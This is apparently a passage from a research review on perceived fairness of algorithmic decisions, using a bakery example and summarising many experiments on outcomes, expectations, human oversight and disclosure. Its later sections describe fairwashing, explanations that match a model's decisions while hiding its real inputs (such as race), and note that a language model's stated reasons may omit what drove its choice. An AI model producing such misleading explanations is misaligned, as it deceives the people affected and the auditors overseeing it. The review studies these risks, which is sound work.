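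A manager might tell decorators, "The program considers only your decorating speeds, and ignores your age and gender." Based on the experiment with hiring notices, this statement should slightly increase perceived procedural fairness. Based on the bank experiment, perceived procedural fairness should fall if the manager adds that older decorators tend to be slower and so get more of the squares.

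Ben finishes eight letters in a round and Ana finishes ten, so it is true to tell him, "You would have got the letters if you could finish 11 of them in a round." If he could compare this explanation with a story about a former decorator who was also slow at letters, he would probably find this one fairer. If he hears only one kind of explanation every round, which kind it is may hardly matter. And if he can't finish 11, he may not find the explanation very satisfying.

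## Effects of the outcome, expectations and the decision-maker

People's fairness ratings usually depend more on whether the outcome favours them than on information about the algorithm. Ana will probably rate the program higher than Ben does, whichever sentence the manager chooses, because she gets the letters. Ratings also depend on what people expected to happen and whether they think a person or a machine made the decision.

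### Passing and failing

*Factors Influencing Perceived Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making* describes an experiment with 579 Mechanical Turk workers. They were told that an algorithm had assessed their past work for the site's Masters qualification, which gives access to better-paid tasks, and that they had passed or failed. The results were in fact random, which the workers learned only at the end.

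Before getting their result, the workers read about the algorithm. Some saw a table in which its error rates were almost equal across groups, such as 6.4% for men and 6.3% for women. Others saw very unequal rates, such as 2.6% for men and 10.7% for women. The researchers also varied transparency by telling some workers that the organisation published the algorithm's features, optimisation process and accuracy, and telling others that it published nothing.

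Failing lowered the average fairness rating by 1.03 points on a 7-point scale, while unequal error rates lowered it by 0.40. On average, the biased algorithm got higher fairness ratings from people who passed than the unbiased one got from people who failed. Adding the pass/fail result to a statistical model that already included the error rates explained about 12% more of the variation in ratings, while adding the error rates to a model that already included the result explained less than 2% more.

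This doesn't prove that people care more about themselves than about discrimination. The researchers tested only one set of unequal error rates, and the table didn't show whether the errors helped or harmed the groups that had more of them. Failing also gave workers evidence about the algorithm. Of the 579 workers, 426 had expected to pass, and anyone who deserved to pass but failed had just seen the algorithm make a mistake. One item on the fairness scale was about whether the process would make mistakes. However, failing also lowered ratings among workers who had expected to fail (p = 0.02), so surprise at a wrong result can't be the whole explanation.

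Transparency had no overall effect and did not noticeably reduce the negative effect of failing. It did increase the penalty for unequal error rates by 0.49 points. The researchers suggest that people expect a fairer process from an organisation that publishes details. That's plausible, but transparency with unequal error rates was one of ten such combinations they tested, and ten tests have roughly a 40% chance of producing at least one significant result by luck. The workers also only read that the details were public and never saw them.

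### How large the effect is

Newer experiments compare how people react to bad news from an AI and from a person. *For Me or Against Me?* (Choi and Chao, 2024) reports six of them, with 2,794 participants in total. In two, participants imagined a dispute with a colleague over credit for a project. Either a human resources manager or an AI system settled it, and participants rated how fair, unbiased and impartial the decision-maker was. The table shows how much lower the ratings were after a bad result than after a good one, on 7-point scales. Each of Choi and Chao's figures for AI is the sum of two published estimates.

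| Experiment | Bad result | Drop for an algorithm or AI | Drop for a human manager |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Factors Influencing Perceived Fairness* | Failing an assessment | 1.03 | Not tested |
| Choi and Chao, students in Asia | No credit or job offer | 0.89 | 1.84 |
| Choi and Chao, American adults | No bonus | 1.51 | 2.35 |

The drops for algorithms in the table are 15% to 25% of the scale's length. In the experiment by Esch and colleagues, an unwanted result lowered distributive fairness by 36% of a 5-point scale, and among the applicants studied by Ochmann and colleagues, the equivalent drop was more than 50%. The two larger drops come from questions about the outcome itself, which someone who has just lost out will naturally rate lower, whereas Choi and Chao asked about the decision-maker.

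In the experiment by Morse and colleagues, telling employees that a hiring algorithm was blind to race and gender raised their ratings of procedural fairness by about 5% of the scale. A gain of that size would leave most of the gap between Ben and Ana in place.

### Ratings during a game

Most of these experiments collected one rating after one decision, but Ben gets a new batch every round. *Dynamic Fairness Perceptions in Human-Robot Interaction* (Claure, Candon and colleagues, 2024) studied how ratings change as a robot's behaviour changes. Forty people played Space Invaders against a robot, Shutter, while a second robot, Nao, shot down aliens for one side or the other. Participants earned an extra dollar for each round they won.

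In the first two-minute round, Nao divided its help equally. In each of the next two rounds, it helped only one player for one minute and divided its help equally for the other. The one-sided minute came first in one round and second in the other. Nao favoured the same player in both rounds, which was the participant in half of the sessions and Shutter in the other half.

After each round, participants watched a video of it that paused three times, and at each pause they rated how fair Nao's support towards them was on a 5-point scale. The averages below come from a later analysis of the same experiment, *The Dynamics of Human Fairness Judgments towards a Robot* (Claure, Narcomey and colleagues, 2026).

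| One-sided help | After 5 seconds | After 60 seconds | After 119 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the first minute | 2.88 | 1.92 | 2.22 |
| In the second minute | 2.82 | 3.25 | 1.82 |

When the one-sided minute came first, ratings fell by about a point. They rose by only 0.30 points during the even-handed minute that followed, and that rise could be due to chance. The researchers concluded that perceived fairness did not recover, but they had asked participants to consider everything up to the point where the video stopped. A minute of equal help doesn't make up for a minute of one-sided help, so a low rating at the end may be an accurate judgment of the whole round rather than lingering resentment. Asking participants about only the most recent minute would show which explanation is right.

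The timing of the one-sided minute made no difference to how participants rated each round as a whole. The two rounds with a one-sided minute averaged 1.60 and 1.63, compared with 3.48 for the equal round.

Surprisingly, whom Nao favoured also made no significant difference. Participants it favoured gave an average overall rating of 2.45, and the others gave 1.96 (p = 0.07). This is weak evidence that outcome favourability doesn't matter with robots. The difference is 12% of the scale, not much smaller than the smallest effect in the earlier table, and with about 20 people per group, a difference that size could easily fail to reach significance. The averages also seem to include the equal round, in which both groups got the same treatment.

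The participants' explanations of Nao's behaviour do suggest some self-interest. They mentioned bias in 23% of the coded remarks when Nao had favoured Shutter, but in only 11% when it had favoured them. Claure and colleagues report that people saw Nao's help as strategic when they gained from it, but general remarks about strategy were about as common in both groups (16% and 19%). On a questionnaire about trust, the favoured participants also marked more of the moral terms as not applicable to Nao (50% versus 33%). Perhaps people more easily see a robot as a mere machine when its bias favours them.

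### A robot that announced its bias

The 2026 paper adds a second experiment, in which 36 pairs of people played side by side. Each player could earn $2 by reaching 1,350 points, so both could win. The robot, Shutter, was now the helper, and it divided its help equally, helped whoever was well behind, or spent 50 seconds of every minute helping the same player. This time it announced its policy before the game and gave a reason whenever it switched to the other player.

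Participants mostly understood what Shutter was doing, picking the correct policy from a list in 85.8% of their reports. They still rated biased policies as less fair than the others, with an average of 2.87 on a 5-point scale compared with 3.71.

That's hardly surprising, because Shutter had no good reason for favouring one player, whereas Ben's program at least has speed as its reason. The experiment also doesn't show whether the announcement raised or lowered ratings, since everyone heard it. The average for biased policies combines the players Shutter favoured with those it neglected, and the two groups may have felt very differently.

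Ratings of biased policies averaged 3.05 during the game but 2.39 once players knew who had earned the bonus, while ratings of the other policies barely changed (3.75 and 3.64). Players had also seen a third minute of bias before the final rating, but the second minute had not lowered ratings, so learning the result more likely caused the drop. Until then, neglected players could still hope to earn the bonus despite the bias.

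### What people expected

Claure and colleagues used expectancy violations theory to predict how expectations would affect these ratings. According to the theory, people hold lasting beliefs about how others will behave, based on social norms and what they know about the individual. When someone acts differently, people pay closer attention to the act and whoever did it. They then judge a bad act more harshly, and a good act more favorably, than if they had expected it. If Ben thinks it is his turn with the letters and gets squares again, the theory predicts a lower rating than if he had expected squares.

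To influence expectations, the researchers first had each participant play a round with Shutter and a computer-controlled player. In the later game with a human partner, Shutter followed the policy that one of the two participants had already seen. The table shows participants' average ratings after they learned the result.

| What participants expected | Biased help | Unbiased help | Difference |
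|---|---|---|---|
| Unbiased help | 2.11 | 3.85 | 1.74 (p = 0.002) |
| Biased help | 2.66 | 3.43 | 0.77 (p = 0.18) |

The larger difference among people who expected unbiased help fits the theory. But the researchers go too far in concluding that bias made no meaningful difference to people who expected it. A difference of 0.77 points is fairly large on this scale, and the experiment may have been too small to establish it. Even people who expected the bias rated it below the midpoint of 3.

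A pleasant surprise did not seem to improve ratings. People who had expected bias rated unbiased help 3.43, while those who had expected no bias rated it 3.85, the reverse of what the theory predicts. The workers who applied for the Masters qualification don't fully fit the theory either, because those who expected to fail and did fail gave the lowest ratings of all. Some may have expected to fail because they already thought the process was unfair. One woman over 54 commented that her age and gender put her at a disadvantage with the algorithm.

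It is also unclear how much expectations caused the pattern in the table, because the researchers could influence expectations but not assign them. The paper also describes the variable inconsistently, in one place as what participants expected and in another as the policy Shutter followed in the game.

It was hard to make people expect bias. After the introductory round, 83% of those who had seen Shutter help the players equally expected this to continue, as did the same share of those who had seen it help the weaker player. But only 39% of those who had seen it favour the other player expected this to continue, as did only 6% of those it had favoured (one person out of 18).

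People can describe a robot's policy correctly and still not expect the robot to stick to it. They may not be wrong, since they were about to play with a person instead of a program, and a change of policy would have been reasonable. Ben could likewise believe that the program considered only speed today and still look forward to the letters tomorrow. Unless he also hears that the rule applies in every round, each new batch of squares may disappoint him again.

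### The same prediction from a model and a person

People also have expectations about machines in general. Mok, Nanda and Anderson (2023), in *People Perceive Algorithmic Assessments as Less Fair and Trustworthy*, showed 179 Mechanical Turk workers ten loan applicants, each with a prediction of how likely they were to repay. Some participants saw predictions from a "statistical model", and others saw predictions from a "credit analyst". After each prediction, participants learned whether the applicant had repaid.

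The model and the analyst made the same ten predictions. In four of them, they rated repayment as very unlikely for applicants who had repaid their loans. These errors affected two men and two women in the unbiased version, and four women in the biased version.

At the end, participants rated the model's predictions 0.33 standard deviations less fair than the analyst's (a standard deviation measures how much ratings vary from person to person). Failing the Masters assessment lowered ratings by about 0.7 standard deviations, roughly twice the effect of labeling the predictions as the model's rather than the analyst's.

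The "analyst" and "model" labels got similar fairness ratings until the first error. After that, participants rated the model lower, especially if the error was part of the biased pattern. The model's rating dropped 0.43 standard deviations more than the analyst's after a biased first error, but the drops did not differ significantly after an unbiased one. By the end, participants rated a biased analyst about as fair as an unbiased model, and two who had seen the analyst's errors affect only women described the analyst as fair.

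The result for biased errors is less certain because random assignment happened to leave the groups unbalanced by gender. Women made up 57% of the participants who saw the model and 35% of those who saw the analyst. Mok and colleagues found no significant difference between men's and women's answers overall, but women may have reacted more strongly to predictions that were unfair only to women.

Hobson, Yesberg and colleagues (2021) found in *Artificial fairness?* that people considered a police decision less fair and less appropriate when an algorithm made it than when an officer did.

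### When the machine seems fairer

Choi and Chao found the opposite. After a bad result, participants rated the AI as fairer than the human manager, by 0.72 points in the experiment with students and 0.53 in the one with American adults. After a good result, there was no significant difference. In another of their experiments, 218 students did a practice round of a clicking game, and either an AI or a research assistant supposedly decided that they needed five more rounds. The students thought the decision was fairer when it came from the AI, apparently because they saw the AI as unemotional.

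Choi and Chao suggest that the conflict with earlier studies arises because applicants in those studies stood to gain something new from an organisation, whereas their own participants already belonged to one and stood to lose. But a bonus or a job offer looks more like a gain than a loss. Being personally affected can't be the whole explanation either, because participants in the experiment by Malin and colleagues imagined being rejected themselves and still rated an AI lower than a human recruiter when neither gave a reason.

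The wording of the questions may explain more of the difference. Two of Choi and Chao's three items concerned bias and impartiality, and many people consider impartiality a strength of machines. Mok and colleagues asked only whether the predictions were fair, after showing participants several obvious mistakes, whereas Choi and Chao's participants had no proof that the AI had made any.

If people think AI is impartial, a warning about bias should make it seem less fair. Choi and Chao tested this with 1,092 people who imagined being refused a bonus. Some also read that an AI can learn the biases of the managers whose decisions it is trained on. The researchers report that the AI no longer seemed fairer than a manager when people read this warning.

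However, their published estimates compare each group with the average of all three groups, not with the manager. Recalculating from these estimates puts the AI about 0.29 points above the manager without the warning and 0.16 above with it. The warning may have roughly halved the AI's advantage, but a difference of 0.13 points could easily be due to chance.

### A person with the final say

Yurrita, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, gave 223 participants a scenario in which a city looks for illegal holiday rentals. For some participants, an AI evaluated a reported property and its result determined whether the owner got a warning letter. For others, a civil servant made the decision after considering the AI's output. The researchers wrote the scenario in the third person so that participants' own wins and losses wouldn't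 affect the ratings.

Participants rated the process about 1.25 points fairer on a 7-point scale when the civil servant decided. They also rated the civil servant and AI together as more able, more benevolent and higher in integrity than the AI alone. Benevolence ratings stayed below the midpoint even when the civil servant decided, perhaps because participants still saw a warning letter as harsh.

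Yurrita and colleagues argue that involving a person makes the process seem fairer because people then see the decision-maker as having more ability and integrity. In their analyses, ability accounts for 1.40 points of the effect on fairness and integrity for 1.23, although the whole effect is only 1.25 points. The two explanations must therefore overlap a lot, and both could reflect a general preference for having a person involved.

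Some of the workers who applied for the Masters qualification, however, had read that staff would consider each of the algorithm's decisions case by case, and this had no significant effect on their ratings. Yurrita and colleagues point out that people in earlier studies mostly supervised an algorithm, while the civil servant in their own study made the decision and the AI only gave advice. That may explain the different results, but the workers had also just passed or failed, which could have mattered more to them than who checked the result.

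Other details of the system made less difference than interviews had suggested. Before the experiment, the researchers interviewed 21 people who rent out holiday properties, and 20 of them judged a decision-maker's integrity by how it reached its decision. Many wanted to know which rule they had broken. But in the experiment, perceived integrity did not differ significantly between an AI that checked fixed conditions and one that calculated a probability. Whether the data came from a public register or from cameras also made little difference. People may care about such details when an interviewer asks them to think carefully about them, but pay less attention when they read about a single system.

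Participants who agreed more with the city's rental policy also rated the process as slightly fairer, by 0.18 points for each extra point of agreement, so they were judging the aim as well as the means. If Ben agrees with the bakery's aim of getting as many cookies as possible, he may also see the process as fairer, whether the program or his manager hands out the squares.

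## Whether disclosure makes judgements more accurate

Disclosure doesn't change who gets the letters, so it may have little effect on Ben's rating. It could still make his judgement more accurate. Testing this requires at least two algorithms, one fairer than the other, and a control group that rates them without being told how either works. The closest studies each lack one of these.

### Three questions for Ben

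Suppose Ben's manager tells him that the program considers only decorating speeds, and then asks him three questions:

1. Which factors does the program consider?
2. How fairly does it take your speeds into account?
3. Overall, how fairly does it allocate the batches?

Researchers can check Ben's first answer against the program and partly check his second, but they can't check his third, which is a verdict. If the program timed Ben while he was using a broken mouse, for example, its measurement of his speed is wrong, and he can object to that whatever he thinks about fairness in general.

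Correctly identifying how an algorithm makes decisions may not change people's other judgements of it. Most players in the second experiment by Claure and colleagues correctly identified the robot's policy, and they still rated the biased policies as less fair. In the bakery, disclosure may not have corrected even people's beliefs about what the robot considered, since two of the four people asked thought the robot that ignored preferences was better at considering preferences and speeds.

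### Is it a mistake to count difficulty?

Chang and colleagues consider it unfair to mark an algorithm down for ignoring difficulty, and there is a practical reason to agree. If Ben gives a low answer to the second question because the squares are tedious, the bakery's programmers may spend a week improving speed measurements that were already fine.

People who judge by their own standards may also have misunderstood the rule. In *Measuring Non-Expert Comprehension of Machine Learning Fairness Metrics*, Saha, Schumann and colleagues (2020) gave 147 people a fairness rule for a decision such as hiring. In the hiring version, women's share of job offers had to equal their share of applicants. Participants then answered nine questions about what the rule allowed, such as whether a hiring manager could always send offers only to the most qualified applicants.

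Participants who said they had applied only the rule answered 7.09 of the nine questions correctly on average, compared with 4.90 for those who said they had used their own ideas of fairness and 4.68 for those who said they had mixed the two. Seven of the questions were true/false or yes/no, so the two lower scores aren't far above what guessing would produce.

Part of this difference comes from the test's design, because someone who understands the rule but deliberately answers by their own standards will get questions wrong. But the people who used their own standards were also worse at explaining the rule in their own words, which suggests that many of them hadn't understood it.

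However, leaving a factor out is also a decision. An employer who pays miners by the hour can't answer a complaint about danger by pointing out that the pay formula doesn't include it. In *Explaining Models*, Dodge, Liao and colleagues (2019) found similar complaints among people who judged software for predicting whether defendants would reoffend. Participants could see which inputs the software used, and several correctly noticed and objected that it left out factors such as how long ago a defendant's earlier convictions were.

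Both sides are right, but about different questions. Difficulty is irrelevant to Ben's answer to the second question, which is about speed, but relevant to his answer to the third if he thinks a fair program would take it into account.

Saha and colleagues also found that people who disagreed with the rule understood it better than people who agreed (7.02 correct answers versus 5.50). In their second survey, which covered 349 people and a wider range of rules, this link was much weaker, with a correlation of 0.11 between understanding a rule and disliking it. Still, there is no reason to expect people who understand a rule to like it more.

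In the second survey, people's confidence in their understanding had no relationship with their scores, which averaged 53%. Asking people whether they understood a disclosure may therefore not show whether they did.

### A test for calibration

Rasel and colleagues describe explanations as a key mechanism for "enhancing perceived fairness", and many researchers judge explanations by whether they raise fairness ratings. Schoeffer and Kuehl (2021), in *Appropriate Fairness Perceptions?*, object that this assumes the system is fair. They argue that an effective explanation should raise ratings if and only if the system is fair.

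Their paper sets out a plan for an experiment on loans, without results. Some participants would judge a system that approves men and women at the same rate, and others would judge one that decides mostly or entirely by gender. Participants would see one of the four explanation styles that Binns and colleagues compared, or no explanation. This design suggests a simple measure:

Calibration gain = (fair system's rating − unfair system's rating, with disclosure) − (fair system's rating − unfair system's rating, without disclosure)

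Suppose the bakery tries two programs. The speed program gives the letters to the faster decorator, and the friendship program gives them to whoever has known the manager longer. These are usually the same person, so decorators can seldom tell the programs apart by watching. Each decorator rates one program from 1 to 7. Before rating, some read nothing, some read a reassuring text that is the same for both programs ("Our advanced system carefully considers what is best for the team"), and the others read what their program actually considers.

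| What decorators read | Speed program | Friendship program | Gap | Calibration gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3.4 | 3.2 | 0.2 | – |
| Reassuring text | 4.4 | 4.2 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Actual criterion | 3.8 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 1.8 |

The reassuring text adds a point to both ratings, so decorators like both programs more but are no better at telling them apart. Disclosing the actual criterion widens the gap between the ratings to 2 points. Most experiments on disclosure test only one program. If the bakery had tested only the speed program, the reassuring text would have looked more than twice as effective as the criterion, raising the rating by 1.0 point rather than 0.4.

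The gain doesn't show whether the ratings rose or fell. A text that cut the two ratings to 3.0 and 1.0 would also score 1.8, but it would fail Schoeffer and Kuehl's standard because it lowered the fair program's rating. That standard assumes that people start out underrating fair systems, which isn't always true. Ben, for example, might have overrated the speed program because he thought it rotated the hard batches. Researchers should therefore report all four ratings as well as the gain.

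Schoeffer and Kuehl also point out that participants must share the idea of fairness that separates the two systems. If some decorators think old friends deserve the easy work, the gap may stay narrow even if everyone understood the text.

When each person rates only one program, the test also needs about four times as many people to measure the gain as precisely as a simple difference between two groups, because the gain combines the random error of four averages.

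### Adding difficulty to the test

The bakery could measure bleedover in the same experiment by varying how tedious the work is. Half of the teams would get pleasant batches and half would get tedious ones that take just as long, so that tedium doesn't affect anyone's speed. Both members of a team would get the same kind, so Ana and Ben would have no reason to envy each other. If tedious work still lowered their answers to the second question, that would be hard to defend as a reasonable judgement of how the program handles speed.

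Suppose people who read no disclosure rate the speed program's handling of speed at 4.5 after pleasant work and 3.5 after tedious work, while people who know the criterion rate it at 4.6 and 4.3. Disclosure has then reduced bleedover, the difference between the two ratings, from 1.0 to 0.3.

Other teams could include one member who does all the tedious batches, as Ben does. If disclosure stopped tedium from affecting his answer about speed but his overall rating stayed low, he would probably have understood the rule and objected to it. If both answers stayed low, he might have misread the question or be fed up. The question about which factors the program considers would help here, but it should come after the ratings because a list of possible factors could suggest ones people hadn't thought of.

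### Which explanations expose which problems

The experiment by Dodge and colleagues comes close to this test. They recruited 160 Mechanical Turk workers, and each judged predictions about six defendants. Half saw predictions from software that was trained on raw court data and counted being African American against a defendant. The other half saw predictions from software trained on data adjusted to reduce this bias. Some individual predictions were also unfair, because changing only the defendant's race would have reversed them. Each worker saw one of the four explanation styles and rated, from 1 to 7, how fair the software's way of making each prediction was.

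On average, participants rated the software trained on raw data as less fair, and the predictions that depended on race as less fair than the others. The gap between race-dependent predictions and the others was larger with sensitivity explanations, which describe what would have changed the result, than with lists of how much each input counts (p = 0.02).

The list was the same for every defendant, so it couldn't show when race had changed the prediction. A sensitivity explanation could show that the defendant would have received the opposite prediction if he had been white.

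However, all the race-dependent predictions were close calls. The average confidence of the software trained on raw data was only 52% for these predictions, so some participants may have rated them lower because they were so uncertain. Case-based explanations would have made the uncertainty especially visible, because they often gave the percentage of matching defendants who had reoffended.

There was also no group without an explanation, so the study can't provide a calibration gain. It compares explanations only with one another.

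Participants' ratings also depended on their own views about using race. About a third considered it fair or neutral to use race in such predictions, and they did not rate the software trained on raw data any lower. All participants had passed a check in which they picked out a factor that the software didn't use, so this group probably knew that race was an input and didn't mind.

Dodge and colleagues conclude that sensitivity explanations best expose this bias, but only to people who object to the use of race. That conclusion is less secure than the main results. The relevant interaction was not significant in their first statistical model (p = 0.66) and became significant (p = 0.03) only after they added people's prior views and tried several versions of the model.

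### Identical recommendations, different ratings

*Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl, 2022) compared two AI systems in an experiment that asked 600 people to decide whether short online biographies belonged to professors or teachers. An AI recommended an answer for each of the 14 biographies and was right about eight of them. In all six errors, it followed gender stereotypes by labelling women who were professors as teachers and men who were teachers as professors.

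One group saw highlighted words from a system that relied on job-related words, such as "faculty". Another saw highlights from a system that relied on words that predict gender, such as "husband". A third group saw no highlights. Everyone saw the same recommendations.

People who saw the job-related words rated the AI's fairness at 3.53 out of 5 on average, while those who saw the gendered words rated it at 2.54. Whether that gap is accurate depends on what "fair" means. If fairness concerns the inputs, the two systems differ and people noticed. If it concerns how errors fall on men and women, the systems are equally unfair because they made the same errors, and the explanations misled people by about one point. Anyone who uses the calibration test therefore has to choose a standard of fairness before collecting the ratings.

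People who gave the lowest ratings overruled the AI 52% of the time, compared with 31% for those who gave the highest. They overruled more of its mistakes but also more of its correct answers, in about the same proportion. All three groups got between 57% and 60% of the biographies right, and the differences were not significant.

Without highlights, people wrongly classed women professors as teachers more often than men professors, by 19.3 percentage points. The gendered highlights cut this gap to 9.7 points, because people made fewer of these errors about women but also more about men. The job-related highlights, which made the AI seem fairer, widened the gap.

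The group without highlights didn't answer the fairness questions because it had seen nothing of how the AI worked. That was reasonable, but it means we can't calculate a calibration gain from this study either.

*Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023) found that explanations listing an AI's inputs made people rely more on the AI whether it was right or wrong. Explanations based on examples increased reliance when the AI was right and did not make people less accurate when it was wrong.

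Those tasks had correct answers, so the result may not carry over to judgements of fairness. If it does, it conflicts with people's preferences, because participants in the studies by Binns and by Dodge tended to rate case-based explanations, which also use examples, as less fair than other styles.

Two other works by the same group show why a second system matters. In *A Study on Fairness and Trust Perceptions in Automated Decision Making* (Schoeffer, Machowski and Kuehl, 2021), 58 people read about automated loan refusals. Those who saw only the applicant's details rated procedural fairness 3.28 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.91 among those who also saw how important each factor was and three changes that would have got the loan approved.

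The pilot used only one lending system, so these extra details might have raised ratings of a bad system just as much. Schöffer (2023), in *On the Interplay of Transparency and Fairness in AI-Informed Decision-Making*, reports the same pattern and warns that designers of problematic systems could exploit it. The bakery's reassuring text is a crude example of such exploitation.

The pilot paper also cites a study by Min Kyung Lee and colleagues in which some people's ratings fell once they understood an algorithm, because it was based on a different idea of fairness from their own.

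### When difficulty justifies a difference

Information about the task can change which system people consider fair. Tong, Jung and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Measuring Perceptions of Fairness in AI Systems* through the problem of infra-marginality. Groups often differ in ways that make prediction harder for one than for another, so an algorithm can have different error rates for each group without treating either badly.

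The researchers surveyed 85 people, mostly with some technical background, about AI systems that detect cancer in patients of two races. In one question, a model trained only on Race A was 88% accurate and a model trained only on Race B was 78% accurate. Participants rated the fairness of three systems that would serve both races:

- 88% accuracy for both races.
- 83% accuracy for both races.
- 88% accuracy for Race A and 78% for Race B.

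When the separate models were equally accurate, or participants didn't know how accurate they were, people preferred systems with equal accuracy. When the separate models differed by 10 points, the system that kept the difference received the highest average rating.

This preference is strange because the first system is better for Race B and no worse for Race A. Tong and colleagues suggest that participants used the separate models as a baseline for judging the new systems. Some may also have doubted that anyone could build the first system. The preference for keeping the difference was clear only in comparison with the 83% system, and the evidence was weaker in comparison with the first system.

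Participants also considered how much training data each race had. When the race with higher accuracy also had 3 or 20 times as much data, they no longer clearly preferred to keep the difference in accuracy. When it had less data, they mostly preferred to keep it. The researchers think people accept a gap caused by a harder task, but not one caused by neglecting to collect data. That fits the ratings, although the researchers never told participants why the accuracies differed.

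The researchers also kept only 85 of the 194 people who finished the survey, excluding those who rushed, gave nearly identical ratings throughout or answered repeated questions inconsistently. These quality checks were sensible, but they would also have removed people whose views on fairness are unstable.

In Ben's case, this gives some support to the view that difficulty is a legitimate consideration. If a supervisor learns that square cookies are slow work for everyone and then thinks it fair that Ben finishes fewer, the supervisor has learned a relevant fact. Everyone in a calibration experiment should therefore have the same information about the tasks. Otherwise, the disclosure might seem to improve people's judgement of the algorithm when it has instead changed their idea of what the work involves.

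### Correcting a false belief

People can know every input an algorithm uses and still misunderstand what it does. Goyal, Baumler and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making*, studied this with 350 people who predicted whether loan applicants would repay on time. An AI gave its own prediction for each applicant, predicting on-time repayment for 60% of the men but only 40% of the women.

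For some participants, the AI used the applicant's gender directly. For others, it used the applicant's university and counted attending a women's college as a disadvantage. Some participants also saw a chart of how each input had affected the prediction.

When the chart included gender, people who saw it rated the AI as less fair between men and women than people who didn't. When the chart included the university instead, seeing it made no significant difference to these ratings. Participants could see that the university counted against some applicants, but they often took this as a sign that the university was bad. One explained a prediction by saying that the applicant "didn't go to a good college".

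After ten applicants, the researchers told everyone that the AI had failed a common test for discrimination, under which women's acceptance rate should be at least 80% of men's. Among people without charts, this alone did not significantly change the ratings, but in the university version ratings fell when people also learned which universities were women's colleges. Among people with charts, ratings in that version fell even without this information. A true statement about the AI's bias therefore seems to have worked best when people could also see how the bias came about.

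This is the clearest case here of a disclosure that corrected people's beliefs, but every version of the AI was biased, so a lower rating was always more accurate. Participants in the university version also read a general warning that AI can discriminate through inputs they might not expect. Such a warning could easily lower the ratings of fair and biased AIs alike, which would be the opposite of the reassuring text's effect. Adding an unbiased AI to the experiment would test this.

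Participants didn't always change their judgement of fairness when the disclosure corrected their beliefs. One wrote afterwards that "if the AI is discriminating it probably has a good reason to".

Noticing the bias did not reliably lead to fairer decisions either. The charts led people to approve fewer women, even in the version where they also led people to rate the AI as less fair. In the university version, the disclosures reversed some of this effect among people who had charts, but their decisions were still no fairer than those of people who had neither charts nor disclosures.

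## Whether the disclosed criteria are the ones the system uses

Telling Ben what the program considers can correct his beliefs only if the description is true. Experiments on disclosure mostly avoid this problem because the researchers invent the algorithm or, like Binns and colleagues, set aside whether the explanations match a real system. A bakery that uses real software has to check that the description is true, which is much harder for some systems than for others.

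### Three ways to hand out the same batches

Suppose the bakery tries three systems in turn, and all three give Ben the squares.

The original program has only two inputs for each decorator, their speeds on letters and on squares, and anyone who can read the code can check this. The statement "The program considers only your decorating speeds" is therefore true until someone edits the code.

The second system is a model trained on old shift records to predict how many cookies each person will finish. Its inputs are speed and which training course the person took, the old one or the new one. The bakery deliberately left out age. But suppose everyone over 50 took the old course and everyone else took the new one. If the model marks people down for the old course, the effect on older decorators is the same as marking them down for their age. The training course is then a proxy for age, an input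 that carries the same information. Telling Ben, who is 55, that the model considers speed and training and ignores age would be literally true, but it would mislead him about how the model treats him.

The third system is a language model. Each morning the manager pastes in the speeds, the rota and the week's staff messages, and asks it to share out the batches according to speed. The manager can't disclose a fixed list of inputs, because anything in the pasted text could affect the answer, including a grumpy message from Ben. If the manager asks for its reasons, the model may reply that Ana is faster at letters. But that reply is also generated text, and it may leave out whatever determined the decision.

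### Explanations that fit the decisions

Conversely, if the second system used age, the manager could say that it used the training course, and this description would fit every decision it had made. *How do I fool you?* (Lakkaraju and Bastani, 2019) proves that an explanation can match a model perfectly while naming the wrong input. The proof uses two inputs that always have the same value, so rules based on either one give the same answers.

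They also tested whether such explanations fool people. They built a model for bail decisions that used race and gender but ignored earlier jail terms and missed court dates. Then they built three simplified explanations that each matched at least 97% of the model's decisions. They showed 41 law students either the model or one of the explanations, and asked whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

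| What participants saw | Race and gender | Jail terms and missed court dates | Would trust the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself | Included | Left out | 9.1% |
| An explanation | Included | Included | 10% |
| An explanation | Left out | Left out | 70% |
| An explanation | Left out | Included | 88% |

Each row covers only about ten people, so the exact percentages are unreliable, but the jump from 10% to 70% is too big to dismiss. It happened even though the researchers had warned participants that the explanations described correlations, not causes.

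In *Fairwashing*, Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019) showed that a company could produce such explanations automatically. Their software searches for short lists of if-then rules that mostly match a model's decisions but treat groups more equally than the model does. In one test, a model predicted who earned over $50,000, and the shares of men and women it put in that category differed by 13 percentage points. The software found a rule list that matched the model's predictions for 90.8% of people but had a gap of 5.8 points.

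An auditor might notice the 9% of decisions that didn't fit. In a second test, on criminal records from Florida, the chosen list matched only 74.8% of decisions, a mismatch that should be easy to catch. Misleading explanations of single decisions are harder to catch. For each of 2,634 women the model had put in the lower income category, the software found a rule list that gave her the same result and showed no gender gap among similar people.

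The fairwashing study shows that misleading explanations are easy to make, but it had no human participants, so it didn't test whether people believe them. *How do I fool you?* provides some evidence that people do, but it measured trust rather than fairness ratings.

Later work pointed out that a dishonest company may not even need special software. *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI* (2023) gives the example of a bank that favours one demographic group and tells a rejected applicant, perhaps truthfully, that doubling their income would have got them the loan. Similarly, "You would have got the letters if you could finish 11 of them in a round" could be true of all three of the bakery's systems, including one that also marks Ben down for his age.

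Honest companies face a version of this problem too. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) examines a procedure that researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed for choosing the reasons to give in adverse action notices, which tell people why a lender turned them down. The paper argues that whether a reason counts as faithful depends on choices that need justifying, such as what to compare the applicant with. In the same way, the manager could defend either of two reasons why Ben got squares. Compared with Ana, who finishes ten letters, Ben's eight look like the reason. If he is instead compared with the average decorator, and that average is seven, his speed counts in his favour and the old training course looks like the reason.

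### Explanations with nothing in them

An explanation can also affect people without containing any information. In a 1978 experiment, Langer and colleagues asked people at a library photocopier to let someone go ahead of them. When the request was small, 60% agreed if they were given no reason, 94% if they were told the person was in a rush, and 93% if the reason was "because I have to make copies".

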